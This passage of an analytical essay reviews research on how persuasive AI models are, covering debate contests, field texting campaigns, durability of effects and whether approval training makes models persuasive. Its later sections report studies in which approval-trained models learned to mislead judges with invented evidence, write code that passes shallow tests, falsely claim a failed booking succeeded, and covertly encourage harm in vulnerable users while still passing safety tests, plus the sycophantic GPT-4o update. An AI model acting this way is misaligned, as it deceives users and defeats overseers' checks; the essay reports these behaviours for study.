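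The small gain from personalization weakens the case for the composite persuader, the imagined AI that uses whichever approach works on each listener. If people differed greatly in what persuades them, information about the listener should have helped more. But the models had only the person's starting opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and political party. An AI that someone had confided in for a year would have far more information.

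The most persuasive combination of all these methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. Among people who had initially disagreed, the estimate was about 26 points. In the 2026 contests against expert humans, newer models with no special training in persuasion had an effect of 13.9 points. They made about 37 factual claims per conversation, while the best combination in the levers study made about 22. The newer models therefore made more claims without having a larger effect, which looks a little like a plateau. But the two studies used different issues, and the contests told listeners each policy's main drawback. The AI also had room to improve in the contests, where 48% of the listeners who began opposed to a policy supported it after the conversation.

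Greater persuasiveness came with some loss of accuracy. In the most persuasive combination, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The newer GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% when given other instructions.

The errors may not have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, though, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Perhaps a model that tries to produce as many facts as possible runs short of accurate claims and starts using inaccurate ones. In that case, an honest persuader would run out of material sooner than one that disregards accuracy.

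### How far more facts could go

The 2026 contests allow a rough estimate of what an AI could achieve by saying more. Judging by the AI's results with and without limits on its length and speed, each doubling of the number of claims added roughly 2.6 points. If this continued beyond the unrestricted AI's 37 claims,

shift ≈ 13.9 + 2.6 × log₂(claims/37)

An unrestricted AI typically wrote six replies of 294 words, about 1,760 words in total, which would take seven minutes to read at an assumed 250 words a minute. The first two rows of the table show the AI with and without the limits, and the last three are extrapolations.

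| Claims | Shift | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9.7 points | 1 minute |
| 37 | 13.9 points | 7 minutes |
| 74 | 16.5 points | 14 minutes |
| 148 | 19.1 points | 28 minutes |
| 370 | 22.5 points | 71 minutes |

Ten times as many claims would therefore add about 8.6 points, but they would take over an hour to read. By the same formula, moving the average reader by 50 points would take about 590,000 claims, or a year of full-time reading. The formula has no ceiling, but readers have limited time, and almost all of them would quit long before the AI's arguments stopped having an effect.

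These figures are only illustrative. Any two measurements will fit a logarithmic curve, and although the curve also fits the other groups in the contests well, none of them made many more than 37 claims. The 4.2-point difference between the two versions of the AI could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8 to 5.5 points, which would put the gain from ten times as many claims between about 6 and 11 points. The estimate also assumes that the extra claims caused the whole difference, that the AI can find 370 relevant facts, and that the listener pays as much attention to the last fact as to the first. The second and third assumptions seem optimistic.

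The reading times may be overestimates, because the restricted AI used only about 27 words per claim, compared with about 48 for the unrestricted one. At 27 words per claim, reading 370 claims would take about 40 minutes, still nearly three times as long as a typical conversation in the contests.

A cleverer persuader might also do better than the curve, depending on why the number of claims matters. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may persuade a little, or that people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. In either case, the AI would need to make many claims. They also suggest that a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular listener. If so, an AI that could guess that argument would need only a few sentences. The levers study found little sign that current models can do this.

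### What remains months later

Much of the measured effect is temporary. When Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 listeners from their contests after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, so AI's lead shrank to 1.5 points. In the charity experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

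The effect seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. In the levers study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the effect kept shrinking by about 60% a month, almost none would remain after ten months, but in another experiment about a seventh of AI's effect did. Comparing these experiments is risky because they used different models and issues. Still, a lasting effect is hard to explain as participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

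The drop in belief in conspiracy theories after a conversation with an AI, however, was just as large two months later. Perhaps rebutting someone's specific evidence has a lasting effect because they don't regain confidence in that evidence. By contrast, people keep hearing new arguments about the pension age from newspapers and friends.

### Getting people to listen

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied how people choose between candidates, which they care about more than most policies. During election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after talking for about six minutes with an AI that favoured her, according to Bailey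 and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. The effects were larger than those of typical video advertisements, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the AI wasn't always accurate, particularly when it supported right-wing positions. Participants had also agreed to talk to an AI they knew would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the results may not carry over to real politics.

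In real campaigns, very few people talk to the AI. Before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, an AI assistant texted more than 1.1 million voters in support of the candidate Chris Taylor, and a little over 10,000 of them, about 1%, replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. A partner at Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, gave a reply rate of 5–10% in Javaid (2026), *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. But the firm's 2.5 million texts that year had led to only 20,000–30,000 conversations, about one per 100 texts, perhaps because it texted some people repeatedly. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people, also about 1%, were willing to talk to an AI about politics.

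Doubling the reply rate would raise the average shift among everyone texted as much as doubling the shift among those who reply. But the reply rate could in principle rise a hundredfold, while a 13-point shift on a 100-point scale couldn't rise even tenfold. A campaign would therefore gain more from finding a way to get more replies than from using a more persuasive model.

Tadepalli also cites covert influence operations as evidence that persuasive AI has had little effect in the real world. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far the campaigns spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This evidence is rather old, though, and a social media post gives an AI much less opportunity to persuade than a conversation does.

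Simon thinks changing an established view is even harder than getting someone's attention. Linch trusts impressions of AI's effects in the world more than the experiments, which is partly why Linch ranks current AI below the median professional persuader. That is reasonable if persuasion includes finding an audience, but a low reply rate is very weak evidence of how well an AI persuades people who are already listening.

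### Why field results may understate AI

The reply rates may not even measure AI's ability to get attention. A Republican strategist told Javaid that in almost all cases a human writes the first text, and the AI takes over only if the voter answers. One voter in Ohio described getting up to five political texts a day and finding them extremely annoying. An AI that joins only after a reply can't do much about that.

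Campaigns have also barely begun to use the technology. Convos, one provider, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and roughly 50 in the first half of 2026. Many Democratic campaigns are wary of it. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns using AI texting to hear from more voters, and only sometimes to persuade them.

The lack of visible influence in 2026 is good evidence against a huge effect but almost no evidence against a small one, which election results would hardly reveal. Tadepalli points out that the midterm polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, and the effect of about 0.2 points implied by a 1.7% reply rate would be invisible beside an error that size. Even a randomized trial with a record of how each person voted would need roughly a million voters in each group to detect such an effect reliably.

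The experiments could also understate how persuasive AI can be. Linch argues that practical and ethical constraints stop researchers from getting the most out of their models, and that published studies lag well behind the latest models. Linch also thinks people understand AI's ability to persuade much less well than its ability in mathematics or hacking.

The argument about attention is weakest for the assistants that people already use. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 Americans, about 56% said they never used chatbots to learn about politics, so more than 40% presumably do at least occasionally. No one needs to text these people to start a conversation. People may also be willing to continue once a conversation starts. Participants in the levers study could have stopped after two exchanges without losing their fee, but they averaged seven. Huxiu warns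 that even small effects could give an AI's owner great power if that AI became the usual way to search, shop and follow politics, but adds that people have often exaggerated the dangers of new media.

How much power such conversations give depends partly on whether their effects add up when the same person has many of them. If each conversation leaves a lasting effect of 1.9 points and the effects add up, ten would leave a shift of 19 points, more than a single conversation achieved on average in any of these studies. If each new conversation only restores what the listener has forgotten since the last one, ten would leave the same 1.9 points as one. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future experiments.

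## Whether persuasiveness is one skill or many

Nearly all the evidence that persuasion is levelling off comes from one task, changing what strangers say about politics by sending them text. This evidence applies to other tasks, such as selling cars or leading a party, only if they draw on the same ability. If they do, we can ask how close AI has come to the upper bound on persuasion and expect roughly the same answer for every task. Otherwise, persuasion has no single upper bound, and we have to ask the question separately for each task.

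If persuasiveness is a single skill, and more of it always brings better results, persuaders should rank in the same order whatever the topic, audience or goal. The person best at changing minds about pensions should also be best at changing minds about housing, at persuading both students and pensioners, and at raising money. Measurements are noisy, so the measured rankings wouldn't match exactly, but they should be strongly correlated.

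### Evidence for a general skill

In the contests with expert humans, AI was more persuasive on every issue and with almost every kind of listener. Hackenburg and colleagues found that its lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points, depending on the issue. They also grouped listeners by 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics, and AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 overlapping groups. The lead was somewhat larger among people who knew little about the issue, as one would expect if AI wins mainly by supplying information.

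No individual human did better than the AI's average either. The team made 318 estimates for 275 people, counting 43 debaters both before and after coaching. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, 4.0 points below the AI. Most people held only about 8 to 25 conversations, so the team pulled each estimate towards the average for that person's group, which makes outliers rarer. Without this adjustment, three people seemed significantly better than the AI, but if everyone had been exactly as good as the AI, about 16 would have looked significantly better by luck.

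This consistency is weaker evidence for a general skill than it seems, partly because the ten issues were all versions of the same task. A car beats every sprinter and marathon runner, but sprinting and marathon running are still different abilities. Similarly, AI's main advantage in these contests seems to be the amount of information it can deliver, which would help on almost any policy issue.

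Another argument is based on general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others and to succeed in most kinds of work. Persuasion is presumably no exception, so a machine with far more general intelligence than any human should also be far more persuasive. Some correlation between intelligence and persuasiveness does seem likely, but the link between intelligence and success is stronger in some fields than in others. Machines can also have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in people, as when they played superhuman chess for decades before they could hold a conversation. And extra intelligence may bring diminishing gains in a field where results depend heavily on unpredictable factors.

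### How little human persuaders differ

In the contests, the standard deviation between persuaders in the same group was only about 0.7 points, while the groups' average effects were between about 5 and 10 points. If persuasion were one powerful skill, we would expect some people to be much better at it than others, as in chess, where a grandmaster beats an ordinary club player almost every time.

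The estimate that ordinary people vary by 0.7 points may be too low. If it were right, the top tenth would be only 1.2 points better than average, even if a tournament picked them out perfectly. The tournament winners did 2.5 points better than random members of the public. Either people vary more than the estimate suggests, or the winners also benefited from practice and larger prizes.

Typing may also have hidden differences in skill in these contests, because it limited everyone to a similar pace. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it too did about as well as the best human group. The gaps between people might be much wider when they are speaking on a stage or in a showroom.

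No single style of persuasion stood out either. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. *Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments* links persuasiveness to characteristics of the writer, but it measured how persuasive readers found the arguments, which is a poor guide to whether they changed their minds.

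### Changing opinions and getting people to act

The petition experiments test this more directly because they measured two outcomes for the same AI persuaders. The versions that changed attitudes most did not collect the most signatures.

The two outcomes also seem to have different causes. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, versions of the AI from which participants reported learning more also changed their attitudes more, with correlations of 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second. The correlations between reported learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16, which are indistinguishable from zero.

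Instructions to the AI had similarly uneven effects. In the first experiment, telling it to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other instructions. But it raised signing by 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the others. In the second experiment, giving information raised signing by 16 points. Two strategies aimed at action each raised it by 21 points: helping people plan when and how they would sign, and leading them through a series of increasingly specific commitments.

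These results don't rule out a shared skill. Because the experiments compared so few versions of the AI, the true correlation between changing attitudes and collecting signatures could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55 in the first experiment and −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, so chance could easily have changed their ranking.

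Rankings of AI models change with the task too. When Costello and colleagues tested models on conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 was better than Gemini 3 Pro at promoting them and worse at debunking them. This may partly reflect what each company trained its model to be willing to do.

Even a single model can persuade well on one subject and badly on another. In Google DeepMind experiments, Akbulut and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro with one-sided information cards. In finance, the model got more people to stake bonus money on their investments than the cards did. On public policy, it changed more minds than the cards but didn't clearly get more people to donate. In health, it didn't clearly get more people to pay for a supplement, and the version told not to deceive was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences about supplements.

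Participants in India also responded differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. But these comparisons combined the experimental conditions, so the differences may reflect how willing people in each country were to change their answers, whatever the persuader did.

### Predicting which messages will work

A skilled persuader should at least be able to recognise a persuasive message. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues, then asked 1,524 people who work in politics to predict them. The practitioners did barely better than chance, and highly experienced ones did no better than the rest. Members of the public predicted about as well as the practitioners once the researchers allowed for the public's tendency to expect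 large effects.

Academics have the same problem. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) found that predictions by 640 behavioural scientists were no better than simple rules, such as assuming that every intervention has no effect. By contrast, *Politicizing mask-wearing* found that academics and practitioners predicted the effects of messages about masks better than the public did. However, it tested only seven messages, and all the groups overestimated how well they worked.

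Asking people which messages they find persuasive doesn't reliably identify the ones that work. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* tested public health messages that people had rated as more persuasive than a standard one. None reliably did better than the standard message at getting people to say they would follow the guidelines. One seemed to work at first, but the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment about two weeks later.

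Predicting what persuades may be so hard because what works keeps changing. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed tests of 617 advertisements by American campaigns, with more than 500,000 participants, in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. On average, seeing an advertisement moved voting intentions by 2.3 points in 2018 and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Individual advertisements were commonly 50% more or less effective than average.

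But campaigners' theories about what makes a good advertisement didn't consistently explain these differences. Anger, testimonials and new facts might help in one election and make no difference in the next. Only one effect was statistically significant in every type of race where the researchers could test it. Pushier advertisements made people like a candidate more, though they didn't consistently win more votes. O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed much wider research on choices such as whether to emphasise gains or losses, and found that a choice that helps on average may still make a particular message less persuasive.

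What persuades people also depends on the subject. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports that arguments about policy tend to benefit from logic and authority, while those about more personal subjects depend more on emotion and relationships. Someone who has learned to win arguments about taxes may therefore have learned little about persuading a friend to stop drinking.

All this counts against a strong general skill in humans, but not necessarily in AI. Messages do differ in persuasiveness, even if people can't predict which will work best. Assuming a bell-shaped spread, the best of ten advertisements would typically be nearly 80% more persuasive than the average. Campaigns currently have to find it by testing, and simulations by Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a typical Senate campaign should spend 10–13% of its media budget on testing. An AI that could identify the best message for any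 audience without testing would have something close to a general skill at persuasion. So far, the best attempt at automatic selection has added only about half a point to the effect of commercial models.

### Selling, bargaining and leading

Political argument is a small part of persuasion, and AI's results elsewhere are less one-sided. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes trials of Javo, a sales agent that Tannenbaum's company trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. On 100 live websites, visitors who engaged with Javo were 21.6% more likely to buy than those who engaged with a leading general-purpose model that had the same tools. But on 20 sites with human sales staff, Javo did only about as well as the staff did, with 11.26% of its conversations leading to a sale compared with 11.20% of theirs.

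If the general-purpose model trailed Javo by the same proportion on those 20 sites, it would have made a sale in about 9.3% of conversations. That would be well below the rate for ordinary shop staff, even though models of this kind beat champion debaters at changing political opinions. The estimate is rough because the sites may differ, but it fits the idea that a lot of information is less useful to someone who just wants to know which size to order.

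Other tasks depend on the listener feeling an obligation. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that randomly assigned some late borrowers to human callers and others to AI callers. Borrowers called by an AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to repay, and those who promised were less likely to follow through. But in an earlier experiment the paper cites, AI callers were as good as proficient humans at getting borrowers to accept an attractive loan renewal, provided the AI callers didn't begin by disclosing that they were AI.

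The lender's AI callers dated from about 2021, so their results are weak evidence of how well today's AI would handle the conversation. But greater fluency may not make people feel bound by a promise to a machine, a feeling they don't need in order to accept a good offer.

Bargaining also requires knowing when to refuse, because anyone can get the other side to agree by giving in to all its demands. In *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025), language models conceded too much compared with human negotiators. Those models are now old, but a contest over political attitudes could not reveal this weakness, because a persuader there has nothing to concede.

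Comedy, seduction and leadership have even less in common with a debate about pensions. A comedian needs timing and surprise, and a long list of facts is unlikely to make people laugh. Seduction depends on whom the other person finds attractive, which arguments are unlikely to change. A leader has to make decisions that turn out well, choose capable deputies and keep people's loyalty for years. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that salespeople, negotiators and politicians might have done better against AI than the people they tested.

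Understanding what someone wants and expressing oneself clearly help with all of these tasks. Persuasion therefore most plausibly consists of several overlapping abilities, so skill at one task is some guide to skill at another, but not a reliable one.

### What this means for "the" upper bound

If persuasiveness were a single skill, we could place all persuaders on one scale, and an AI that surpassed the best humans at one task would probably surpass them at the others at about the same time. Different tasks would still have different ceilings, because a ceiling also depends on the listener. It is far lower for an accountant with a suspicious invoice than for someone choosing between two novels.

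If persuasiveness is several skills, an AI can be superhuman at one and still worse than a shop assistant at another. It could also be close to the ceiling on typed political argument and far below the ceiling on winning someone's trust over a year. We could then infer almost nothing about the second from evidence of a plateau in the first.

A low ceiling on any one task is also little reassurance, because a persuader usually wants a result and doesn't care how it comes about. Someone collecting signatures can ignore opponents and look for supporters who haven't signed yet. A thief who can't convince the accountant that an invoice is genuine might befriend a colleague who can approve the payment. Such a persuader is limited by the ceiling on the easiest method of reaching the goal, which may be much higher than the ceiling on the method that researchers happened to measure.

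## Whether training on human approval makes AI persuasive early

If persuasion is several skills, AI could master some of them long before others, and anyone who expects it to master them early needs a reason. The usual reason is the way companies train chatbots:

1. Developers train models on human approval, which means adjusting them towards answers that people rate highly.
2. People give high ratings to answers that seem right, whether or not they are right.
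3. Training therefore makes models better at convincing people, even when they are wrong.
4. Most other abilities get no such push, so persuasion arrives early.

The first premise is true, although ratings are one of several things developers train on. Experiments support the second and third premises, and the fourth is the weakest.

### How ratings reward convincing answers

The main form of approval training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Asking them about every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, typically fitted so that

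probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters prefer confident answers to hesitant ones three times out of four, the reward model will score the confident ones about 1.1 higher. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The reward model learns the raters' mistakes along with their good judgement, so the chatbot can raise its score by exploiting those mistakes.

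Suppose a chatbot is right half the time, and raters approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so they approve 60% overall. If it makes its wrong answers convincing enough for raters to approve 65% of them, overall approval rises to 72.5%. To get the same rise from accuracy alone, it would have to be right 81% of the time. On hard questions, learning to sound right may be much easier than becoming that accurate.

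Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. For the passages, they tried one reward model based on judgements of similar answers and another based on general chatbot ratings. People then had three minutes to judge each answer, or ten minutes for each program, and earned more for judging correctly. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it changed the judgements considerably:

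| Task | Rise in approval | Rise in share of wrong answers approved | Judges' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, specific reward model | 6 points | 24 points | 43% → 59% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9 points | 23 points | 41% → 48% |
| Programs | 14 points | 18 points | 31% → 46% |

In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. Although nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, they had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tended to run.

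The judges were easy to persuade, though, because they had little chance of checking an argument against the text. They had three minutes, and the passages averaged roughly 3,800 words, which take about fifteen minutes to read.

### When users supply the ratings

Companies can also train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did this with simulated users and a small model that had already been through safety training. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to say it had booked the ticket, or to suggest the trip was a bad idea. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.

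In one version, only 2% of the users of a therapy chatbot rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Adding safety examples to the training reduced the harm only slightly but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

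These results show what approval training can do, but not how often it does so with real people. Language models played the users, and background notes implied that the vulnerable ones were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to identify than vulnerable real users usually would be.

A milder version did happen with real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check.

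Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. User approval had thus helped cause the problem and then helped the model pass review. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

### Pleasing people and changing their minds

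Flattery is in one way the opposite of persuasion, because a flatterer adopts the listener's opinion rather than trying to change it. Approval training could even make a model less willing to persuade, since users are likely to give a thumbs-down when told they are wrong. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme, instead of changing them.

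The experiment by Wen and colleagues is better evidence for the argument, because people accepted wrong answers they would otherwise have rejected. But they had no prior opinion about the passages and no reason to resist. It is much easier to get someone to accept a plausible answer about a story they haven't finished reading than to get them to change their vote.

Flattery may still help a persuader later, if people come to trust a chatbot that always takes their side. It can also push them into something they were already half inclined to do, such as signing a petition for a cause they support.

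Approval training may also have taught AI to write long, fact-filled answers, which seem to be why it won the contests with expert persuaders. Wen and colleagues cite research in which people approved flawed answers that were long or assertive. They also cite a model that learned from upvotes on a question-and-answer site to write longer but worse answers.

Models also use persuasive techniques when nobody asks them to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated everyday conversations with five models, covering marketing, politics, mental health and requests for simple explanations. A language model found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of the models' 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of popular human replies to similar questions on Reddit. Appeals to logic appeared in 69% of the models' replies and 23% of the human ones.

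These figures are less alarming than they sound, because the list of techniques included encouragement and logical argument, which a helpful answer would often contain. The study didn't measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind, or compare models before and after approval training. Poungpeth and colleagues plausibly attribute differences between the models partly to approval training, but the models also differed in many other ways.

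### Whether persuasion is harder to train than mathematics

A computer can check a mathematical proof or run a program's tests almost at once, and a model can learn from millions of such checks. Finding out whether a message changed someone's mind takes longer and gives a much less reliable answer. Suppose one version of a persuader moves people one point further than another on a 100-point scale, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 6,300 conversations with each version. At fourteen minutes each, that is nearly 3,000 hours in total.

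Approval ratings measure whether people liked an answer, and they are quicker to collect than data on how far it changed their opinions. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) used data on opinion change. They first trained a small model on conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing to write persuasively. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments, teaching it to prefer the one that had changed readers' opinions more.

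In an experiment with 835 Americans, training on persuasive arguments increased the model's effect on attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. The last stage of training, the one most like RLHF, added only 0.03. This counts slightly against the idea that training on preferences is especially effective at making models persuasive. But the last stage reused data from the one before, and with about 175 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 0.2. Oddly, GPT-4's arguments did no better than a neutral text, so the experiment may be a poor guide to other models.

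A simulated listener would provide much faster feedback. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, rewarded a small model for changing the stated opinion of another model. Training raised its average effect over three rounds of conversation from 0.21 to 0.38 points on a seven-point scale. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, averaged 1.27 points without this training.

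The trained model also became more persuasive to two other simulated listeners, so it hadn't only learned the quirks of the one it trained with. But before training, it had already moved one of those two by 1.34 points, over six times as far as it moved the listener it later trained with. When simulated listeners differ this much, success with them is weak evidence of success with people. Cheng and You asked 45 people whether a simulated listener's reactions seemed reasonable, but didn't test whether the trained model was better at persuading humans.

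A company with a popular chatbot could get around much of this problem. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the sycophantic update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a few thousand hours of conversation would be easy to collect. The company wouldn't have a record of what users believed before and after the conversations, but it could ask them, or train on something it can observe, such as whether they bought a product. Slow feedback is a reason to expect persuasion to improve later than mathematics, but only until a developer decides to measure persuasion on a large scale.

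Evolution gives another reason to expect AI to surpass humans in mathematics before persuasion. People have been persuading one another, and resisting persuasion, for as long as they have had language, and those who did both well presumably left more descendants. Skill at proving theorems can't have mattered nearly as much. Humans may therefore be much closer to the limit in persuasion than in mathematics, which would make them harder to overtake in persuasion.

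But the evolutionary argument is more convincing about persuasion in person, because evolution shaped persuasion between people who could see and hear each other and would probably meet again. The activity at which AI has beaten the experts, typing facts to a stranger, is recent.

### Which ability came first

AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers in experiments run from October 2025 to May 2026. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The next month, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof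 with Claude, the company's AI.

By these dates, persuasion came first by several months, but the achievements aren't comparable. The debaters lost by a few points, apparently because the AI wrote more and faster. For more than 160 years, every mathematician who tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis had failed. No AI has done anything similar in persuasion, such as winning a mass following for a cause that nobody could previously popularize.

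The Riemann proof also illustrates why feedback matters. It was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but there is no equivalent way to check whether a speech will win an election.

A modest version of Altman's forecast has come true, since AI is already better than expert humans at persuading strangers by text but is not yet superhuman at general intelligence. This is less impressive than it sounds, because AI will presumably surpass people at many particular tasks before it surpasses them in general. It is too early to judge whether this happened "well before" superhuman general intelligence, as he predicted, because we don't know when that will arrive.

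Training on human approval probably made models more convincing, but it does not seem to have made persuasion advance faster than other intellectual abilities, as the argument for early persuasiveness requires. Developers have also trained models on mathematics and code, where feedback is better, and have seen more dramatic gains there.

### How developers classify the risk

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dropped the company's persuasion scale. It tracks only risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, impossible to achieve with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

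OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't meet these criteria, without saying which ones it failed. The last two seem the hardest to meet, because propaganda is old and its effects usually build up slowly. Measurement is less of an obstacle, because researchers have measured persuasion in tens of thousands of people. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

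Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even a "research category", OpenAI's label for possible severe risks that need more study. But the research category "Long-range autonomy" covers part of persuasion, because it includes an AI's ability to trick people when it must do so to carry out something like a cyberattack.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction five months later. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Flynn, King and Dragan announced a warning threshold for harmful manipulation. A model would reach this threshold if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm.

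OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, with influence operations and election interference as examples. It sets three risk levels for cyberattacks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. In August 2026 the company began rewriting its Preparedness Framework again, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes this to cybersecurity risks.

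Monitoring makes sense for influence operations, which depend on what users do with a model. It is less suited to manipulation that a model learns by accident in training, particularly if the model manipulates only a few vulnerable users. Testing may also miss such manipulation. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and sometimes scored better.
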